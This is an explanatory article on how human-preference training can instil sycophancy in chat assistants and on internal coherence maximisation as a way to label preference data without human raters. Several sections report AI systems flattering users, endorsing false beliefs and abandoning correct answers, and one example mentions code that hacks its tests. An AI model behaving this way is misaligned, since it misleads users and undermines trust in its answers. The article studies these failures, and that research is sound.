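# Training reward models and chat assistants on labels from internal coherence maximisation instead of human preferences

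## How human preferences train an assistant, and how rater bias gets in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for turning a language model into a chat assistant. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one in each. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The method became prominent in 2022 with InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, and Anthropic described its own version the same year.

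Training on human preferences treats raters' choices as a measure of quality, so the assistant also learns the mistakes and tastes that raters share. The best-documented case is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) replaces raters' choices with labels that are consistent and predictable from one another according to a language model. How much this could reduce sycophancy depends on how much of it came from raters.

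### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the base model on example answers written by people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, used about 13,000 prompts for this step. Developers go beyond this step because good demonstrations are expensive, and because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

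The next step therefore collects comparisons between answers, and each recorded choice is a preference label. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn the worker saw two answers, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The first batch held 44,000 such comparisons, along with 42,000 in which workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. Researchers call the collection hh-rlhf, and much of the work on sycophancy relies on it.

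Bai and colleagues largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. They told workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. OpenAI's contractors, who had passed a screening test and received training, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

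To build the reward model, developers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts words, and put in its place one that outputs a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater chooses A. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice, so the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Over many thousands of labels, the scores settle at values that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding 5 to every score would change no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

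Reinforcement learning comes last. The assistant (in technical writing, the policy) writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant's probabilities towards answers that scored well. No person labels anything at this stage, so human judgement reaches the assistant only through the reward model. Because the reward model is imperfect, developers also charge the assistant for drifting from the model it started as:

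maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(assistant ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly the objective favours high scores. The exact ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(β × r), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The odds between two answers therefore change exponentially with the difference in their scores.

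The procedure works well by the raters' own standard. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

### Random error and shared bias

Some labelling errors favour no particular kind of answer, such as when a tired rater misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong box. Reward models can tolerate many such errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting a quarter of the labels at random lowered a reward model's accuracy only from 0.843 to 0.804 on RewardBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward models still performed fairly well with 30% of labels flipped, though their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

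Arithmetic explains both results. If raters truly prefer A 73% of the time and 30% of labels flip at random, A will win 0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.3, or 59%, of the labelled comparisons. A's lead is smaller than it would be without the flips, but more labels still make it more certain.

Rater bias is a systematic difference between people's labels and the quality they were asked to judge. When raters share a bias, collecting more labels does not remove it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the recorded preference as p₀ + fδ, where p₀ is the unbiased probability of preferring an answer, f is the fraction of labels that the bias affects, and δ is how far it moves them. If two answers are equally good and a fifth of the labels lean 15 percentage points towards the more soothing one, the split becomes 53 to 47. Ten times as many labels would only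 measure that split more precisely, and a reward model that fits it exactly scores the soothing answer ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12 points, higher. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no direct evidence for their hypothesis that stress and distress bias raters, but their algebra holds for any shared bias.

Agreement among raters does not expose such a bias, because raters who share it will agree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from four-fifths of their labellers and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 72.4% for the labellers used in training and 69.6% for the others, and they took the small drop as a sign that the models had not merely learned the habits of particular people. But the drop would also be small if the models had learned a bias common to all the labellers.

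### Agreement in the hh-rlhf labels

The classic evidence that preference labels reward sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2024). The researchers first documented sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user doubted a correct answer. All five had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the labels of the hh-rlhf dataset.

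GPT-4 compared the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of the data on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression using only those features correctly predicted 71.3% of the workers' choices on unseen pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data did about as well, so the features captured most of what was predictable about the choices.

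No single feature changed the probability that workers would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though its rank varied with the set-up. Workers also favoured truthful answers, but rewarding both becomes harmful when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either endorsed or corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's error above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher in 45% of cases. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.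 These workers had not written the prompts and were not defending their own beliefs, so some of the apparent preference for flattery may come from being unable to tell which answer is right.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to slant feedback on a text towards the user's opinion of it and to repeat a user's mistakes. The researchers also tried best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Choosing from more answers reduced both the repetition of mistakes and agreement with users' wrong answers. The same reward model picked less sycophantic answers when the researchers prefixed the conversation with a request for truthfulness, so its ordinary scores did not minimise sycophancy.

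The experiment does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the raters. The Claude 2 reward model was trained on human labels for helpfulness but AI labels for harmlessness, and the assistant was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and in an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said its changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal. This was the company's own diagnosis rather than a controlled comparison, and the feedback came from ordinary users rather than hired raters.

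### How optimisation enlarges a small tilt

A six-point effect in the labels seems too small to produce assistants that cave in so readily. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how it could. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and let A equal 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that does not. Under the ideal solution given above, reinforcement learning makes endorsement more common exactly when

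Cov(A, exp(β × r)) > 0

with the covariance taken over the answers the starting model would write. In words, endorsement spreads if endorsing answers are over-represented among those with high rewards. When optimisation pressure is gentle, the condition comes down to comparing two averages: sycophancy rises if endorsing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong pressure the extremes matter more, and a handful of endorsing answers with very high scores can reverse the result.

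Suppose the starting model endorses the false belief in 30% of its answers, each endorsing answer scores 0.12 points more than each correcting one, as in the earlier example, and β is 10. Training then multiplies the odds of endorsement by exp(1.2), about 3.3, which raises the share of endorsing answers to 59%. If the starting model endorsed the belief in only 1% of its answers, the same reward would raise the share to about 3%, so the bias adds far fewer endorsing answers when the starting model rarely gives them.

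Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one, since only these can move the two groups' scores relative to each other. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that a rater picks the endorsing answer, and then average over the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' preferences correctly, the average reward gap is positive exactly when this average is positive. The average can be negative even if raters usually favour the endorsing answer, because strong preferences count for more than weak ones. For example, if raters pick the endorsing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 10% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly below zero.

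To see how common the gap is, the team added a user's wrong belief to factual questions and generated, for each question, 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it. Publicly available reward models scored the endorsing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model made answers more sycophantic on those prompts as N grew, and less sycophantic on the others. This may explain the mixed results with Claude 2.

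The experiment supports the link from reward to behaviour better than the link from raters to reward, because it measured a tilt in finished reward models without tracing it back to the labels they had learned from. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a rater may favour an answer because it matches their own belief, and that this should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. The hh-rlhf workers did both, but the study did not test whether separating the two roles helps.

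### How much of the tilt comes from raters

The most direct check of the labels themselves reflects less badly on the raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work often counted any agreement as sycophancy, although a user who is right deserves agreement. They had a language model grade 41,783 interactions from three collections of human preferences: hh-rlhf; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, with annotators from five countries. For each interaction, the model recorded whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, on a scale from 0 to 6. In validation tests, its grades matched human judgements of inappropriate agreement about 92% of the time.

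| Collection | Preferred answer agrees more | Equal | Preferred answer agrees less | Gap | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, raters prefer agreement much more strongly when the user is factually right than when the user is morally wrong. Chatbot Arena voters show the reverse, and Community Alignment annotators slightly penalise misplaced agreement. The result depends on who is choosing, which claims they see and what instructions they get, so "human preferences" is evidently too coarse a category.

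This weakens the simple explanation that people like flattery and models learn to supply it, but training on the labels could still encourage excessive agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when a dataset contains many valid claims, its labels can favour agreement for good reasons, and a reward model can still learn from them to favour agreement in general. Whether this happens with these labels is unknown, since the team trained no models on them.

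Sycophancy also has causes other than rater bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI judges whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness increased agreement, and that placing a profile of the user just before the question increased it more, by about seven percentage points. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the rate at which an open model abandoned correct answers under pushback rose from 12% to 32% during preference training on model-written pairs that no human had labelled.

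Shapira and colleagues nevertheless read their analysis as support for feedback that does not come from people. This view is testable. If the bias comes from raters, labels made without raters should carry less of it, and an assistant trained against an ICM-labelled reward model should be less sycophantic than one trained the same way on human labels.

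## How internal coherence maximisation labels preference data

Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced internal coherence maximisation in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (June 2025). They assume that a base model has already learned concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness from its training text, so developers should only need to draw these out rather than teach them.

The method turns every task into claims that are either true or false. A comparison between two answers becomes two claims, that the first answer is better and that the second is better. For Alpaca, a public collection of user requests with two answers to each, the base model is given the request, both answers and the claim "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". The prompt ends with "I think this Claim is", and the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" as the next word are used as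 its judgment of the claim.

Base models often did no better than guessing when asked to label a claim without any examples. They do better when the prompt also contains other claims with labels, because a model trained to predict text will continue a pattern. ICM relies on this ability to continue patterns, although nobody has checked the labels in the prompt.

### The score

Every candidate set of labels D gets a score:

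U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. The algorithm takes each claim in turn, puts all the other claims and their labels in the prompt, and records the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the claim's current label. P(D) is the sum of these logarithms. Each logarithm is zero or negative, so P(D) reaches its maximum of zero when the model assigns every label a probability of 1 given the others. Wen and colleagues expect high values when all the labels follow a single concept that the model recognises. Each calculation of P(D) takes one pass through the model per labelled claim, so the search needs a lot of compute on large sets.

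I(D) counts violations of logical consistency. For comparisons, the only rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. The formula runs over ordered pairs, so it counts each contradiction twice. The constant α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues start it at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 when the search rejects too many labels.

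The rule is there because repetition sways a base model. If every label in the prompt is "True", the model will tend to predict "True" for the next claim whatever it says. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: that honesty is better than lying, that lying is better than honesty, that correct code is better than code that hacks its tests, and that hacking the tests is better than correct code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 under the sensible labelling and 0.95 when all four labels are "True". At α = 50 the scores are:

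| Labelling | Probability of each label | α × P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are better | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| All four statements are true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |
| Lying and hacked tests are better | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |

The contradictory labelling scores almost seven points higher. At α = 20 it would still score slightly higher, at −8.1 against −8.4, and the sensible labelling scores higher only when α is below about 18.5. Adding more statements of the same kind would not change which labelling scores higher, since the gain in predictability and the penalty for contradictions would grow in proportion.

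The same weakness appeared on real data. Wen and colleagues found that a search that simply maximised U(D) left many contradictions. When they removed logical consistency altogether, the labels for Alpaca almost always collapsed into a single repeated answer. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and the results there were only moderately worse.

### The search

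Two thousand claims have 2^2000 possible labellings, far too many to compare. ICM therefore uses a search modelled on simulated annealing, which accepts some changes for the worse, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution.

The search begins by randomly labelling eight claims. Wen and colleagues found that labelling the whole dataset at random, or with the model's unaided guesses, often trapped the search in a poor labelling from the start. With no starting labels, the model had too little context to infer the task.

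Examples with random labels help because even wrongly labelled examples show the model what kind of task it has and what form the answer should take. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues analysed the algorithm in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026). Compared with no examples, four randomly labelled examples raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with candidate solutions, and by about 13 on TruthfulQA.

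Each step of the search then picks a claim. The claim may already have a label, which allows later steps to correct earlier mistakes. Unlabelled claims with a logical link to a labelled one get extra weight, for example 100 times as much, so once the search has labelled "A is better than B", it is likely to pick "B is better than A" soon afterwards. The base model reads the claim along with the existing labels, and the search provisionally adopts the label to which the model assigns the higher probability.

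If the new label contradicts an old one, the algorithm lists the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and takes the one with the highest score. It does this before accepting or rejecting the new label, so a correct new label can replace an older, incorrect one. A simpler procedure would have rejected the new label because of the contradiction.

Wen and colleagues describe the repair as choosing the best consistent option, but their pseudocode adopts that option only if it raises the score. Under the pseudocode's rule, the four statements in the example could stay "all true" once labelled that way, because fixing one pair gains only two points and may lose more than that in predictability. So repair should work best early, before a run of identical labels has built up. Shrivastava and colleagues used a simpler rule in their own experiments on Alpaca. Of the two opposite claims, the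 one that the model rates as more likely true gets "True" and the other gets "False", so a general bias toward the word "True" makes no difference.

Last comes the decision to accept or reject. If the repaired set scores higher than the old one, the search keeps it. If the score changes by some negative amount Δ, the search keeps the new set with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is the temperature. At step n,

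T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 × ln n))

The temperature starts at 10 and falls to about 1.8 by step 100 and 1.3 by step 1,000. In practice it never reaches its floor of 0.01, because that would take more steps than any computer could run.

Scores often fall when the set grows because every added label contributes another negative logarithm. At α = 50, a label to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 lowers the score by about 5.3 points, unless it also makes other labels easier to predict. The search would accept such a label 59% of the time at the first step, about 5% of the time at step 100, and less than 2% of the time at step 1,000. A label with a probability of 0.99 lowers the score by only half a point, and the search would still accept it about two times out of three at step 1,000. Shrivastava and colleagues suggested that ICM might benefit from this by labelling easy claims first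 and using them as examples for the hard ones. But when they imitated the effect by reusing only the model's most confident predictions, it added little beyond ordinary bootstrapping, in which a model's predictions from one round become the labelled examples for the next.

It is unclear which parts of ICM make it effective. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important term and see logical consistency mainly as protection against collapse. Shrivastava and colleagues found that bootstrapping and enforced consistency were the most useful components, and that together they performed nearly as well as training on golden labels without computing mutual predictability. The two views differ less than they seem to, because bootstrapping also chooses each label based on other labels, which tends to raise mutual predictability indirectly. But if bootstrapping and consistency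 are enough, ICM may not need its elaborate score or temperature schedule.

### What the wording has to settle

The last row of the table reverses every sensible label. These labels are still consistent with each other, and a model that has seen enough of them can work out the rule and predict the rest. Consistency and predictability are therefore not enough to distinguish a labelling from its reverse.

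Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an older method from 2022, has this problem in its simplest form. It looks inside a model for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite values. Wen and colleagues point out that it does not identify which end of that direction represents truth. A researcher who tried a related technique on a model's activations described the results in the comments on the forum post announcing *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The researcher reported the better of the two possible directions, and choosing it requires some knowledge of the right answers.

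ICM relies on the wording of the task to break the tie between the sensible labelling and the reversed one. "True", "better" and "helpful" have ordinary meanings, and a base model gives those meanings some weight even when the examples in its prompt contradict them. If the reversed labels had a probability of 0.85 each instead of 0.9, their score would be −32.5, well below that of the sensible labelling.

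An experiment on TruthfulQA suggests that meaning does influence the direction of the labels. Wen and colleagues used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and started the search with labels that were all wrong. If the first examples alone determined the direction, the final labels should have been mostly reversed, but accuracy fell only moderately. Another commenter on the forum post, who had been replicating the project, thought that consistency and "semantic anchors" such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" contributed much more than mutual predictability.

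ICM therefore depends heavily on the task description, which can be inadequate. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Because the instructions asked only which poem was better, ICM did no better than chance. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that most methods of this kind settle on the most salient feature of the data even when the prompt names a different one.

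ICM is "unsupervised" only in the sense that people do not provide the labels. They still choose the prompts and collect the pairs of answers to be compared. They write the task description, which for Wen and colleagues' chat assistant was the question "which response is more helpful, harmless, and honest?" They also write the logical rules, and a rule can reveal more about the correct labels than it appears to. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule used on TruthfulQA grouped answers to the same question by their golden labels. Four false answers naming four different cities had to be labelled all true or all false, so one obviously wrong answer revealed that the other three were wrong too. The rule for comparing two answers does not reveal labels in this way, because it holds whichever answer is better.

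In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a plain-language summary of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues accept that the method gives developers limited control over the resulting model and still needs human input. They suggest pairing it with a constitution, a written list of principles for the assistant's behaviour. ICM would label which answer follows each principle better, and people would check that the model understood the principle as intended.

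The search is limited to fairly short examples because many of them must fit into one prompt. A later variant avoids this limit by fine-tuning the model on the labels. Once the labels exist, training proceeds as it would with human labels.

### Coherence as a theory of self-improvement

Labels that a model makes for itself contain no new information about the world, so it is not obvious why training on them should improve accuracy. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose an explanation. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its probability under the model, built up one answer at a time:

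coherence = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

If the model's probabilities are mathematically consistent, the order of the answers does not matter and the sum is the logarithm of their joint probability. Language models' probabilities are only approximately consistent, because the order of examples in a prompt affects them.

The paper gives an example about sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use it, and divide evenly among four combinations: mustard or some other sauce on the burger, with ketchup or some other sauce on the fries. For burgers alone, mustard is a better guess than mayonnaise, at 35% to 30%. But mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 0.3, and each other combination only 0.175, so "mayonnaise" for both questions is the most coherent pair of answers, with a coherence of −1.74 against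 −2.51. Answering each question separately would miss that pair.

The negative of coherence is also the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's probabilities. A coherent set of answers compresses well, typically because a few regularities explain many of them. On this account, a model's separate guesses contain scattered errors that do not compress, and searching for a more coherent set removes them.

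ICM's mutual predictability is similar to coherence, but it conditions each answer on all the others, whereas coherence uses only the earlier ones. If the sauce example also included a 1% minority who put jam on both foods, and nobody else used jam, then jam on either food would make jam on the other certain. Mutual predictability would therefore give "jam, jam" a perfect score, the same as "mayonnaise, mayonnaise", but its coherence would be only −6.64. Qiu and colleagues connect their comparison to a long-standing philosophical debate about whether beliefs are justified by supporting one another in this circular way.

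If all the preference labels are reversed, coherence penalises the first few, because nothing yet suggests that the words mean their opposites. Mutual predictability doesn't have this early penalty, because it scores each label given all the others. Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to favour similar answers when the set is large and extra examples barely change the model's predictions.

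Their main theorem concerns a learner who has some correct labels. The learner picks the set of answers that fits them best, after subtracting a penalty for the length of its description. The theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy, and the bound is highest when the probabilities behind the description come as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. Qiu and colleagues take a pretrained model to be the best available approximation to that process. A related result shows what the guarantee depends on:

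accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

N is the number of correct labels, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and G is roughly twice the number of bits the model needs to describe the true answers. With 10,000 correct labels and a δ of 5%, accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 71% if the model needs 200 bits. If it needs 2,000 bits, the guarantee drops to about 10%, which is worthless for a choice between two options because random guessing would get 50%.

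Self-improvement should therefore succeed when the truth is easy for the model to describe. Qiu and colleagues also state the condition as a comparison, in which the true set of answers must be more coherent than the average set drawn from the model. The model can get many individual questions wrong, as with the burgers, and still meet this condition. They warn that if the condition fails, the search may settle on a set that is "coherent-but-false".

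The theorem does not apply directly to ICM because ICM has no correct labels to fit. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the model's pretraining can take the place of those labels, but they support this only with a heuristic argument. They also caution that the method with the best worst-case bound may not perform best in practice, and they have not compared it with other forms of regularisation.

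### When the base model's expectations are skewed

For preference labels, the "true" answers are the judgements of quality that developers wanted. The theory implies that ICM corrects a base model's scattered mistakes but keeps its systematic leanings. If the model wrongly favours an answer in one comparison, the labels on other comparisons will often predict the opposite, and the search can correct the mistake. But a consistent preference for answers that agree with the user is itself a compact pattern, so the search would tend to keep it.

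The search is sensitive to small differences in label probability because its score sums over many labels. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 0.90 to each label based on quality and 0.93 to each label based on agreement. Over 1,000 claims, the labelling based on agreement would score about 1,640 points higher at α = 50. Both labellings obey the rule that two opposite comparisons cannot both be true, so logical consistency would not favour either.

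A falsehood may sound plausible alone, but it has to fit with many related truths. Qiu and colleagues give this as a reason for optimism and offer some evidence for it. They took GPT-5's solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, some honest and some deliberately deceptive, and measured the probability that a small model with 0.6 billion parameters assigned to them. When the model read each solution alone, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities than the honest ones. But reading the related solutions together raised the probabilities of the honest ones more, and the size of this increase distinguished honest solutions from deceptive ones.

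That argument applies better to mathematics than to taste, because an incorrect derivation contradicts correct ones, while a set of preference labels can consistently favour flattering answers without any contradiction.

Another of their experiments shows that coherence can increase while quality falls. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, then had it rewrite its answers for 2,048 rounds, each time with its other answers in view. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, although there were three times as many scientific questions, and the model eventually described photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues call the set-up lightly cherry-picked, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results.

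The choice of model matters too. Qiu and colleagues compared base, chat and reasoning models from the Qwen3 family on how well the coherence of other systems' answers matched those systems' public rankings. As the models grew larger, the match improved most for base models and least for chat models. They conclude that training on human preferences makes coherence track accuracy less closely, which would favour using a base model to make labels. However, the rankings came from public votes on Chatbot Arena, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred answer more often agreed with the user.

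## Alpaca: small reward-modelling tests and attempts to reproduce them

If a base model can already recognise helpful answers, a model trained on its ICM labels should judge answers about as well as one trained on people's choices. Wen and colleagues first tested this on preference data from Alpaca, using Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight base model. They used 2,048 pairs of answers for training and 933 for testing. One person had chosen the better answer in each training pair. Four people had judged each test pair, and the majority's choice counted as the golden label.

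This was reward modelling on a small scale. The Llama model learned to judge which of two answers was better, but nobody used its judgments to train an assistant. Its accuracy measures how well it predicts people's preferences, which is only indirect evidence about sycophancy in conversation.

### ICM against one annotator per pair

| What the model learned from | Accuracy on the test pairs |
|---|---|
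| ICM labels | 68.0% |
| Human labels, one per pair | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o labels | 65.2% |
| CCS, with no labels | 53.0% |

Wen and colleagues write in their abstract that ICM outperforms crowdsourced human supervision. In their plain-language summary, they call it "competitive with" training on human labels, which fits these numbers better. The 2.5-point lead amounts to about 23 of the 933 test pairs. With that many pairs, an accuracy near 67% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, nearly as large as the lead. Both models judged the same pairs, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but human labels could plausibly have come out ahead on another test set.

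GPT-4o, a chat model that OpenAI had already trained on human feedback, produced labels about as useful as a single annotator's. Replacing people with a capable AI system therefore does not by itself explain ICM's result. Wen and colleagues also asked commercial chat models to judge the answers directly, without examples, and ICM beat them by a large margin.

CCS did little better than guessing, even though Wen and colleagues reported whichever was more accurate, its labels or their reverse. They did this because CCS cannot distinguish the two. CCS also scored lower than ICM on mathematics (67% against 77%) and TruthfulQA (63% against 91%), although the TruthfulQA consistency rule revealed some of the answers.

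### Why the test cannot reveal shared bias

A majority vote makes the test labels more reliable than the training labels, because independent mistakes often cancel out. Suppose each rater picks the wrong answer a quarter of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least two out of three raters are wrong is

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156

A majority vote of three raters is therefore wrong 15.6% of the time, compared with 25% for one rater. Four raters give the same figure if a coin flip settles ties. Training labels with fewer random mistakes than a single annotator's could score better on this test, which may be why ICM came out slightly ahead.

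Voting does not remove a bias that raters share, and can make it slightly stronger. Suppose one answer in a pair is worse but more flattering, and each rater has a 60% chance of choosing it. A majority of three will then choose it 64.8% of the time, because voting amplifies whatever most raters tend to choose.

A model with less of the raters' bias would score lower on Alpaca, so ICM's lead is not evidence that its labels are less biased. If the majority preferred a flattering but worse answer in 5% of the test pairs, a model that always recognised the better answer would disagree with the golden label on all of those pairs, while a model that had learned the raters' bias would agree with it.

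The assumption that raters make independent mistakes is doubtful too. The Alpaca preferences probably come from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project on methods that learn from human feedback. A related package, *alpaca eval*, includes 650 examples with four human labels each. AlpacaFarm's organisers tested applicants on 25 questions where most of the project's authors had agreed on the answer, and hired the 16 applicants who agreed with the authors most. They later dropped an annotator whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. This screening removes careless raters but also selects people with similar tastes.

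The organisers also told annotators to use their own judgment and preference. Wen and colleagues asked the base model a slightly different question, which answer was more helpful and harmless. If AlpacaFarm is the source, the human-labelled model was trained and tested on annotators' answers to the same question, an advantage that ICM did not have.

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on identifying bloggers' gender. Given two posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the one by the man. The golden labels came from what the bloggers had reported about themselves, not from raters' opinions, so the test could expose mistakes that people share. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time on a sample of test pairs, while ICM reached 80%, the same accuracy as with golden labels.

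Much of that advantage did not depend on ICM. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that the base model reached about 75% on this task with no examples, whereas Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. With golden labels, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues got about 78%, so any labelling method could add only about three points. They were unsure why their figures differed from Wen and colleagues', but suspected that the prompt format was partly responsible.

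### Equally accurate labels can work differently

Wen and colleagues tested whether Llama models simply tolerate wrong labels, in which case any labels of similar accuracy would do. They made a second set of labels with random mistakes and the same overall accuracy as ICM's. Models that saw ICM's labels in their prompts always did substantially better than models that saw the second set. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) found a similar advantage for labels representing the opinions of particular groups.

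A prompt holds up to 160 Alpaca examples. If a quarter of the labels in a full prompt are wrong at random, those 40 labels will obscure any rule behind the other 120. ICM's mistakes are more likely to follow the same rule as its correct labels, so the model can learn that rule more easily, even if it differs somewhat from what people wanted.

This advantage may not last with more data, because only the random mistakes would average out. Wen and colleagues compared the two sets of labels only as examples in a prompt, so their result does not show which would be better for training a large reward model.

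The Alpaca labels almost always collapsed without the rule against contradictions, but Wen and colleagues say that removing the rule often leaves the best results unchanged and mainly makes bad runs more common. Without examples, the base model's accuracy was about 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA. This may have made Alpaca more vulnerable, because there was less to counteract the model's tendency to repeat a label.

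### Simple methods come close

Shrivastava and colleagues tried several simpler methods on the same datasets to find out which parts of ICM produced its results. On Alpaca, a single example with a randomly chosen label brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with examples that had golden labels.

Mathematics was harder. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at about 61% with four randomly labelled examples, but reached about 68% with 16 examples that had golden labels. Two rounds of bootstrapping closed much of this gap. On Alpaca, there was almost no gap for bootstrapping to close.

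The researchers then tried fine-tuning. In one method, the base model judged both claims about each Alpaca pair without seeing any examples, and the researchers resolved contradictions using their simpler consistency rule. They fine-tuned the model on 512 examples labelled this way, used the updated model to label the next batch, and went through the training data three times. This almost matched fine-tuning with golden labels on Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA.

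Across the datasets, random labels in the prompt recovered 53–93% of the gap between an unaided model and one with many golden examples, while bootstrapping combined with the consistency rule recovered 83–100%. The corresponding ranges for fine-tuning were 62–96% and 91–99%.

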